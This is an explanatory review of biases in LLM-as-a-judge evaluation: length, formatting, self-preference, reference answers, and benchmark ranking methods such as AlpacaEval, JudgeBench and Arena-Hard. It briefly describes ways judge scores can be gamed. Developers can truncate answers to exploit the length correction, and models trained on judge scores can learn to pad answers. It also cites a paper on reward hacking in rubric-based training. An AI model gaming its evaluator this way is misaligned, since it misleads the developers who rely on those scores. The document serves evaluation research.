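Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found a much stronger preference for length. Four models summarised 200 Guardian science articles, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a consistent winner or a clear choice, and the correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25.

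The researchers then set a target length for each summary of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words in each summary and sent it back to the model until its length was within a tenth of the target. Winning summaries had been 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones on average, and were now about one word longer. The longer summary still won 57% of the time.

Controlling length removed most of the advantage, but it also limited how much of the article a summary could cover. Some of the original 74% may have reflected a reasonable preference for more complete summaries. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings to distinguish this from a preference for length, and they present their results as a test of the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

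*AudioJudge* (2025) roughly controlled for quality by looking only at pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties. Every model it tested as a judge preferred the longer answer. This bias hardly affected the ranking of the systems, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias didn't favour any particular system. It could affect the ranking more if one system always gave longer answers.

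### Correcting win rates for length

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change the results. When they told the baseline model to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, its win rate against its own standard answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, the win rate rose to 64.3%.

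To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

probability of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline. The instruction term allows for some tasks being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is:

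length = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for that model. The tanh function levels off as its input grows, so the first few hundred extra words matter more than the next few hundred.

Suppose a model is slightly worse than the baseline, with a model term of −0.4, and φ is 1. Leaving out the instruction term, the regression predicts:

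| Model's answer compared with the baseline's | Length term | Total | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0 | −0.40 | 40% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.76 | 0.36 | 59% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 0.96 | 0.56 | 64% |

If the model usually writes answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, it appears to beat the baseline. The correction sets the length term to zero for every instruction, which gives the model a win rate of 40%.

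After the correction, the concise, standard and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9%, 50% and 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered only 38 models, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level.

The correction worked less well for some other models. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues measure the variation relative to each model's average score, which makes the improvement look more consistent because the correction raised those averages.

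Some of the remaining gap may be real, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an argument that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, setting the length term to zero also removes credit for useful content. The paper also describes an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

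Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that do well and are about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the failures to shortness and predict that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how large the length coefficient could become reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

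### Headings, bullet points and other polish

Soumik tested for formatting bias by presenting the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Soumik varied which format came first, so position bias can't explain the results. On the same kind of scale as before, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and only +0.10 for GPT-4o.

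Readers may also find markdown clearer, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with the stronger preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the lower end of that range could plausibly match human taste, but 97% is probably too high. The experiment covered only one kind of formatting and didn't test tone or formality.

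These pairs show that formatting can decide a comparison when the content is the same. LLMBar comes closer to testing whether polish can outweigh better content, because it pairs a clearly better answer with a worse one that has some superficial appeal. With a basic prompt, Soumik's judges picked the better answer in 66.5% to 83.5% of 200 pairs. The judges clearly didn't always see past the superficial appeal, though it may not explain every mistake.

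Asking for a step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87% and reduced its preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. But a prompt that combined this analysis with a detailed rubric, with the answers shown in both orders, raised the preference for markdown to 0.73. Converting both answers to the same format before judging, as Soumik recommends, may be more reliable, but it wouldn't work when formatting is part of the user's request.

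### Early evidence of favouritism

Liu and colleagues were concerned that G-Eval might favour text written by language models. They used a collection in which annotators had compared summaries of the same news articles by freelance writers and GPT-3.5. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than the human-written ones, even when the annotators had preferred the human-written summary.

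The annotators' preferences are a weak standard, though, because they agreed so little (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). With agreement that low, the group of summaries where "people preferred the human version" is close to a random selection. A judge that rated GPT-3.5's summaries slightly better in general would then score them higher in every group, and those scores would not necessarily be wrong.

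Liu and colleagues also suggest that the model may judge summaries by the same criteria it uses to write them. The writer and the judge were different models from the same company, so the experiment can't show whether the judge prefers text from related models or model-written text in general. Using a judge from an unrelated model family would help distinguish the two.

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing the win rates that language-model judges and people gave each model on MT-Bench. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. However, both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether this was self-preference, and they saw no easy way to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality.

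A later comparison by Dubois and colleagues shows why a high score for oneself is hard to interpret. These are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo from three judges:

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
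| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 13 to 17 points higher than the other two judges did. But it also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 10 to 12 points more than they did, and all its win rates were closer to 50%. It may have been worse at telling models apart, in which case only a small part of the difference would come from self-preference. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

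### Can a judge recognise its own writing?

One proposed cause of self-preference is that models recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. Each model summarised news articles, then compared its summaries with those written by another model or a person. It had to pick the better summary in one test and its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

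All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries. The researchers had no human ratings for comparison, but for each pair of models, the rates at which the two preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If, for example, GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own 55% of the time on the same pairs, the total would be 115%. Two judges with the same standards would total 100%, so the extra 15 points would mean that the judges disagree, each in favour of its own summaries.

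Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. For comparison, the researchers trained other versions on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or judging length, and found the same linear relation between recognition and preference.

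Judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models wrote before the training, so higher quality doesn't explain the stronger self-preference. Still, training a model to pick its own text in a pair could also have changed how it picks the better text. Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference.

They also tried labelling the summaries with their sources, sometimes incorrectly. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary was labelled as their own. On the other dataset, and for Llama 2 generally, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

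### Controlling for better answers

A model that writes the best answers should often choose its own when it acts as judge. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate deserved preferences from undeserved ones. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but mostly when those answers were right. Some undeserved preference remained, especially on questions the judge had answered badly. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

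Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three unrelated models instead. It measured a model's bias toward its own answers by subtracting the win rate this panel gave the model from the win rate the model gave itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while the panel gave them 54.5%. Qwen therefore underrated its answers by 2.2 percentage points relative to the panel, even though it chose them more often than not.

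On this measure, self-preference was large in small models and close to zero in large ones. It was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Rewriting both models' answers in the same style reduced self-preference. The score for the untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 when another model rewrote all the answers to be more attractive. This suggests that style is one cause, although the rewriting may also have hidden real differences in quality.

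A simpler explanation for the small models' result is that they are bad judges and their own answers are also bad. A judge that picks winners at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If the panel gives those answers a win rate of only 10%, the judge gets a self-preference score of 40 points even though it has no preference.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish self-preference from unreliable judging. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to that competitor. They counted as self-preference only the difference between how often the judge wrongly picked its own answer and how often it wrongly picked the other model's. If both rates are 50%, the judge is unreliable on those questions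 but doesn't favour itself.

| Judge and task | Picked its own losing answer | Difference from another model's losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

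The smallest Qwen model behaved just like the coin-flipping judge. Across all the tests, the control accounted for 89.6% of what earlier methods would have counted as self-preference. The remainder can still distort a close comparison, for example when a judge gives its own answers an extra 10 or 20 points on questions it should lose. The largest remaining effects were often in bigger models, which developers are more likely to use as judges.

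When Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery's summary experiment with this control, the self-preference disappeared. GPT-4 picked its own losing summaries less often than other models' losing summaries. However, the test used only 104 summaries for XSum, and GPT-5 decided which ones had lost. The other models' losing summaries may also have been closer to winning than GPT-4's, which would make them more reasonable choices.

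Whether a judge appears to favour its own answers still depends on the measure used. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it. Terra, one of two GPT models in the study, placed its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. Yet it scored its own answers 0.75 raw points lower than the other judges did. A strict judge can give its own answer a low score and still rank it near the top, so raw scores can hide favouritism. However, Terra's answers came second overall, so some of its high rankings were deserved.

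### Labels and related models

A judge that sees an author's name can favour that author without recognising anything in the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, using text that the models had not written. Each model chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored each other's selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

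Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, the average self-preference among the eight judges whose scores varied enough to be useful was almost exactly zero.

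The researchers then labelled some selections as the judge's own and others as another language model's, regardless of their true source. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own, and the same selections scored about 0.4 points higher with that label than when attributed to another model. The effect was just as large when the label was false. Developers can avoid this bias by removing names and other signs of authorship from the prompt.

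A text keeps its model's writing style even when the model's name is removed. Chae and colleagues deliberately excluded style from their experiment, so their result without labels doesn't rule out self-preference in judging ordinary text. A simple program could still identify the model from its story selections 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

A judge may also favour models that learned from it. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers from a stronger one, and the student can pick up the stronger model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested for this favouritism by training copies of the same small model, Mistral 7B, on data from three strong models. The strong models then judged the students against each other and tended to favour the ones trained on their own output.

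Comparing the judges controls for the students' quality. If judge X gives its own student a 60% win rate against judge Y's student, and Y gives X's student 45%, the 15-point difference must come from the judges, because both scored the same answers. The difference doesn't show which judge is wrong, or whether each favours its own student. An unrelated judge or a group of people could help settle that.

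It is harder to choose an independent judge when models may have learned from other models' answers. A developer can easily avoid using GPT-4 to judge GPT-4, but may not know whether a competitor's model learned from GPT-4's answers.

### When a preference is an error

Like LLM judges, people prefer longer and more polished answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, the preference for longer answers was 17.3% among LLM judges and 12.9% among people. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length or style because people in its data had similar preferences.

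Whether such a preference is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If a developer wants to predict which Hawaii post users will choose, and users prefer longer posts with headings, a judge should share that preference. The error is then the difference between the judge's preference and the users', such as the gap between Soumik's two annotators and the judges that nearly always chose markdown. Removing the effect of length completely would make the prediction worse.

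If the score is supposed to measure something narrower than preference, such as factual accuracy, length and headings shouldn't affect it, even if people like them. The same is true when the user has asked for a short answer. A preference that people share can also become a problem once developers use the judge's scores as a target, because a model can learn to add length without adding anything useful.

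Authorship is a simpler case. If users like a particular model's style, a judge predicting their choices can reasonably take that into account. But an author label doesn't change the text, so a judge that changes its score because of the label is making a mistake.

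## Judging answers that can be wrong

Most open-ended answers include claims that somebody could check. Users may disagree about how long a travel post should be, but a post that puts Honolulu on Maui contains a mistake. A judge's agreement with human votes doesn't show whether it catches false claims, because the voters may have missed them too. Researchers therefore also test judges on answers they already know to be right or wrong.

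### Misled by the answers in the prompt

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary math problem on its own but accept a wrong answer to the same problem when acting as a judge. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had a similar weakness.

The researchers measured the problem using ten mathematics questions with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, making 20 judgments. A judgment failed if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

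| Method | Failures in 20 judgments |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 14 |
| GPT-4 solves the problem first, then judges in the same reply | 6 |
| GPT-4 solves the problem separately, and its solution becomes the reference answer | 3 |

GPT-4 works out its own solution in both of the last two methods, but it can see the assistants' answers while doing so in only one of them. When it could see them, it often made exactly the same mistake. Ten questions are too few to show that solving the problem separately works better than solving it first in the same reply, but the drop from 14 failures to 3 is unlikely to be chance.

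### Errors in MT-Bench's references

MT-Bench's reference-guided prompt uses solutions that GPT-4 wrote, and many of them are faulty. Inflection AI, the developer of a rival chatbot, gave the first public warning in *Inflection-2.5* (2024), which reported that nearly 25% of the reasoning, mathematics and coding examples had incorrect reference solutions or questions with flawed premises. The company released a corrected set, on which its own model's results were closer to what it expected from other benchmarks.

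Inflection had a commercial interest in the correction, but a later check found more errors. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, counting each turn separately, and found 15 faulty. Their count includes solutions that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning and excludes coding, so the two figures don't conflict.

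If GPT-4's reference answer is wrong, the judge may favor an assistant that makes the same mistake and mark a correct answer as wrong. GPT-4 itself and models trained on its output probably benefit most.

### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues also tested how much a judge depends on its reference. They had finance professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, each of which took about an hour. One question is about telephones leased for two years from 1 April, at a total cost of $21,000. The expense up to 31 December covers nine of the 24 months, so it is $7,875, regardless of how much the customer has paid so far.

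Six models answered these questions and the 40 corrected MT-Bench questions. Human annotators, including the same finance professionals, marked the answers, failing any that contained an error. Five of the models then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Because the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself, they could calculate its agreement with the annotators separately for the two groups. These are the kappas for three of the judges:

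| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Reference it wrote itself | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

In these comparisons, writing its own reference answer helped every judge, but only on questions it could answer. This probably explains why the method worked for Zheng and colleagues, who were testing GPT-4 on basic mathematics. The method is least useful when developers evaluate a new model on questions too hard for the judge.

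A model can write the reference answer, as long as somebody checks it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when they were given human-written references and 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's verified answers, a difference within the margin of error. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 when the researchers deliberately put an error in the human-written one. Krumdick and colleagues recommend at least verifying every reference, but warn that a judge favours its own answers more when it uses references it wrote than when it has none.

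### When judges overrule a reference

The deliberately wrong references should have made the judges fail nearly every correct answer, but some answers still passed. In most of these cases the judge's reasoning was faulty. For instance, it stated that the answer and the reference agreed. In others, the judge identified the reference as wrong and passed the answer anyway.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) counts it as a failure when a judge overrules the reference answer. It replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and tested whether judges still graded by the reference. The judges' reliability dropped sharply because they relied on what they had learned in training instead. Overruling is useful when the judge is right and the reference is wrong, but a judge with outdated knowledge may also reject a correct reference, such as one naming the current holder of a record.

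References can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared reference-based verdicts on 624 answers with human judgments of factual correctness. The verdicts marked five wrong answers as correct and 66 correct ones as wrong, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A match with the reference was therefore strong evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. Giving judges retrieved facts roughly doubled the average score of 26 correct answers that had been marked wrong based on the references.

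### Too generous without a reference

Judges without a reference answer tend to pass wrong answers more often than they fail right ones. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found this in experiments covering three languages, reported in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. In some settings, adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the judges' correct-or-incorrect decisions, and a comparison with some human annotations showed that the changes were generally improvements. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

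A generous judge can still have high overall accuracy. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study from the National University of Singapore, had 14 models judge feedback that the models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

If 90 out of 100 pieces of feedback are correct, a judge that misses three quarters of the mistakes can still judge about 89 of the 100 correctly, slightly fewer than a program that approves everything. Developers should therefore report how many mistakes a judge catches separately from its overall accuracy.

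*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate single answers on a scale and found that the ratings bunched near the top, because most answers look good on their own.

### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones. Its questions are difficult and already had answer keys or, for coding, automatic tests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each test item pairs a right answer with a wrong one to the same question.

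Using one model to write both answers makes the test harder, because the judge can't rely on differences in writing style between two models. It also limits the effect of self-preference. Some correct answers failed the automatic check because of their formatting, so the researchers had a second model check the answers and removed any where the two checks disagreed. The final set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

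Each judge sees a pair of answers in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a basic prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. The first score is better than guessing, although Tan and colleagues describe it as no better. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would pick the right answer in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero.

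Models with built-in reasoning did much better. With the second prompt, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and o3-mini, a later model, reached 80.9%.

A judge's score was also close to the share of the questions it could solve itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. But checking an answer is a somewhat different skill from producing one, since the two scores differed more in some subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding questions but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, whereas GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it.

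### Large gains on JudgeBench, small ones on MT-Bench

By 2026, the best judges made few mistakes on JudgeBench. In *Reliability without Validity*, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 95.6% of pairs, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o. These percentages aren't comparable with those from 2024, because each judge gave only one verdict per pair. The same judges were much closer together on MT-Bench:

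| Judge | Kappa on JudgeBench | Kappa on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.489 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 0.511 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.653 | 0.435 |
| GPT-4o | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.283 | 0.465 |

Llama ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Someone who chose a judge by its agreement with MT-Bench's human votes could therefore pick one that often misses errors.

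JudgeBench may underrate GPT-4o, because every pair comes from a question that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Sonnet's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. But Llama 3.3 70B didn't write any of the JudgeBench answers and did no better than GPT-4o, so this handicap can't explain most of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6.

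### Essays, advice and fiction

The gains on JudgeBench suggest that a newer judge is more likely to detect a false claim or a broken argument in an essay, at least when it can work out the right answer. They don't show that it is better at judging style, emotional effect or originality. JudgeBench contains no creative writing, although *Reliability without Validity* lists it among the benchmark's subjects. The differences on MT-Bench are small and its human labels are noisy, so they don't settle the question either.

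References also help less when there are many good answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on several kinds of long text. With its built-in reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B judged whether a long analysis reached the right answer with 49.7% accuracy without a reference and 78.8% with one. On research reports, reference material raised its accuracy from 55.7% to 58.7% in one collection and lowered it from 37.6% to 30.8% in the other. The benchmark has no references for creative writing, where giving the judge a rubric barely changed its accuracy (61.6% without, 60.7% with).

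Even a good reference can make judging worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judges the original article made their error reports more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A summary can leave out a detail from the reference, or include a different one, without being wrong. Similarly, a reference post about Hawaii might lead a judge to penalise a post that covers different places there, while a guidebook would help the judge check the facts.

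Source material is particularly useful for judging advice. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that its sources didn't give enough information. In three runs, a judge given only the reply found nothing wrong with it. When the judge was also given the sources, it noted that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

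Bad advice may also be harder to recognise than openly harmful text. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues found that judges without references were unreliable at identifying safety problems in financial advice, but did better with obvious harms such as violence (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026). A judge's high score on mathematics or coding questions doesn't show that it can assess financial advice.

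Essay graders can agree about an error and still disagree about how much it matters. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer to a Thai bar exam question that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it 1 for that reason, while two others gave it 7 and 8. GPT-5.4 Pro identified the same omission and gave it 5.5, and two other LLM judges gave it 5.5 and 6. Those scores are close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score near that average.

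## Judge scores used to rank and train models

Developers combine hundreds of a judge's verdicts to rank models, or use its scores to decide which answers a model should learn from. Combining verdicts cancels out much of the judge's random error but not its biases, and training on the scores can teach a model to exploit those biases.

### Comparing every model with a baseline

The number of model pairs to judge grows quickly as models are added, so AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model only with a fixed baseline model. Adding a model then takes one set of comparisons, however many models are already ranked.

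In AlpacaEval, the judge receives two answers to each instruction in random order and outputs the probability that the new model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the new model's win rate, before the length correction that Dubois and colleagues added.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, an early version of GPT-4. For each prompt, it first writes its own answer, then rates on a five-point scale how strongly it prefers one model's answer to the other's. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model and costs about $20.

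Both benchmarks try to predict the ranking that Chatbot Arena produces from its users' votes. That ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead 51.4% of the time.

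Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks' rankings of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's ranking from April 2024:

| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.642 |
| Pairs of models separated | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

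A benchmark separates two models if the 95% confidence intervals around their scores don't overlap. Confidence agreement adds a point for each pair that the benchmark and the voters both separate in the same order, subtracts a point if the orders conflict, and adds nothing if either doesn't separate the pair. By that definition, a benchmark's agreement couldn't exceed the share of pairs it separates, but it does for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, probably because the researchers left out the 14% of pairs that the votes couldn't separate.

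Twenty models form 190 pairs. The Kendall figures imply that Arena-Hard put 171 of these pairs in the same order as the voters, AlpacaEval 169 and MT-Bench 156, so Arena-Hard led AlpacaEval by two pairs. The paper's headline correlation of 98.6% comes from a separate test on hard English prompts in which the researchers corrected both rankings for style.

The results also depend on the judge and the models tested. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation fell to 0.705. Dubois and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 for length-corrected AlpacaEval with 38 models, while *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.821 with nine. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports a confidence agreement of 75.5% for Arena-Hard, compared with the original 90.9%.

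### Why a high correlation can miss close models

Suppose 20 models form ten pairs of near equals, with a clear gap between each pair and the next. A benchmark puts the ten pairs in the right order, but within every pair it ranks the worse model first. Each model is then one place away from its true rank, and Spearman's correlation is:

1 − 6 × 20 / (20 × (20² − 1)) ≈ 0.985

That is almost exactly the main figure Arena-Hard reports. Kendall's correlation is also high, at 0.89, because the benchmark orders 180 of the 190 pairs correctly. But when a developer is choosing between two similar models, the benchmark is less accurate than a coin flip. Most pairs are easy to order, which raises the correlation, but developers seldom need help with those pairs.

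Separating close models also takes many prompts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated how many for Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer version with 750 prompts. When a judge compares each of two models with the same baseline, a prompt helps to separate them only if they receive different verdicts. If the better model gets the better verdict on 55% of those prompts, a test needs 617 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

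Even with the best baseline, only 61% of prompts were informative, so the test would need 1,012 prompts in total. With the worst baseline, it would need 1,372. Arena-Hard v2.0 is too small in both cases, but it is large enough to detect a bigger difference. If a model comes out ahead on 60% of informative prompts, the test needs only 251 to 341 prompts in total.

### Replacing a saturated benchmark

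Strong models have scored near MT-Bench's maximum since GPT-4's 8.99 in 2023. The remaining differences are hard to distinguish from noise, which helps explain why MT-Bench separated fewer than a quarter of the pairs in the 2024 comparison.

Li and colleagues used a language model to filter for harder questions. GPT-4 Turbo checked 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for seven qualities, including specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six qualities and sampled the rest across 250 topics. They also tried the filter on WildChat, another collection of real conversations. A benchmark of 250 filtered prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, compared with 0.455 for 250 random prompts.

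However, the filter changes what the benchmark measures. The request for a Hawaii travel post would probably fail the filter because it calls for creativity but little problem-solving or technical accuracy. Arena-Hard v2.0 partly makes up for this with 250 creative writing prompts.

A fixed baseline can become outdated too. If two new models beat an old baseline on nearly every prompt, both win rates approach 100% and the benchmark can no longer separate them.

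The company behind Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still ranks current models by live votes on users' own prompts, which avoids a fixed set of questions. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists Gemini 4 Argon among the additions to its text ranking. In July 2026, Arena also introduced AutoEval, which scores a new model before enough people have voted on it.

AutoEval uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes, rather than prompting a general-purpose model to act as a judge. According to Arena, this reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and can rank a new model in under an hour. On models released after its training data ended in April 2026, AutoEval's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. It picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their ratings differed by over 10 points. Even live votes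 can't separate models within 5 points of each other.

Other new benchmarks use checklists, as HealthBench does for medical conversations. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists similar benchmarks for law, finance, science and writing.

### Circular verdicts and the choice of baseline

Ranking models by comparing each one with a baseline assumes that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A would also beat B. A judge's verdicts may not follow this rule. Suppose a third assistant writes its Hawaii post as a restaurant guide. A judge might prefer the family's post to the hiker's because it is more accurate, the hiker's to the restaurant guide because it is more vivid, and the restaurant guide to the family's because it is more detailed. Each verdict is reasonable, but there is no best post because each one loses to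 another.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for circular preferences in AlpacaEval, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts on three models were circular for about 4% of instructions when the models clearly differed in strength, and for 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% regardless of how similar the models were. Position bias contributed to the circular verdicts, but GPT-4 Turbo also gave some when swapping the order of the answers didn't change its preferences.

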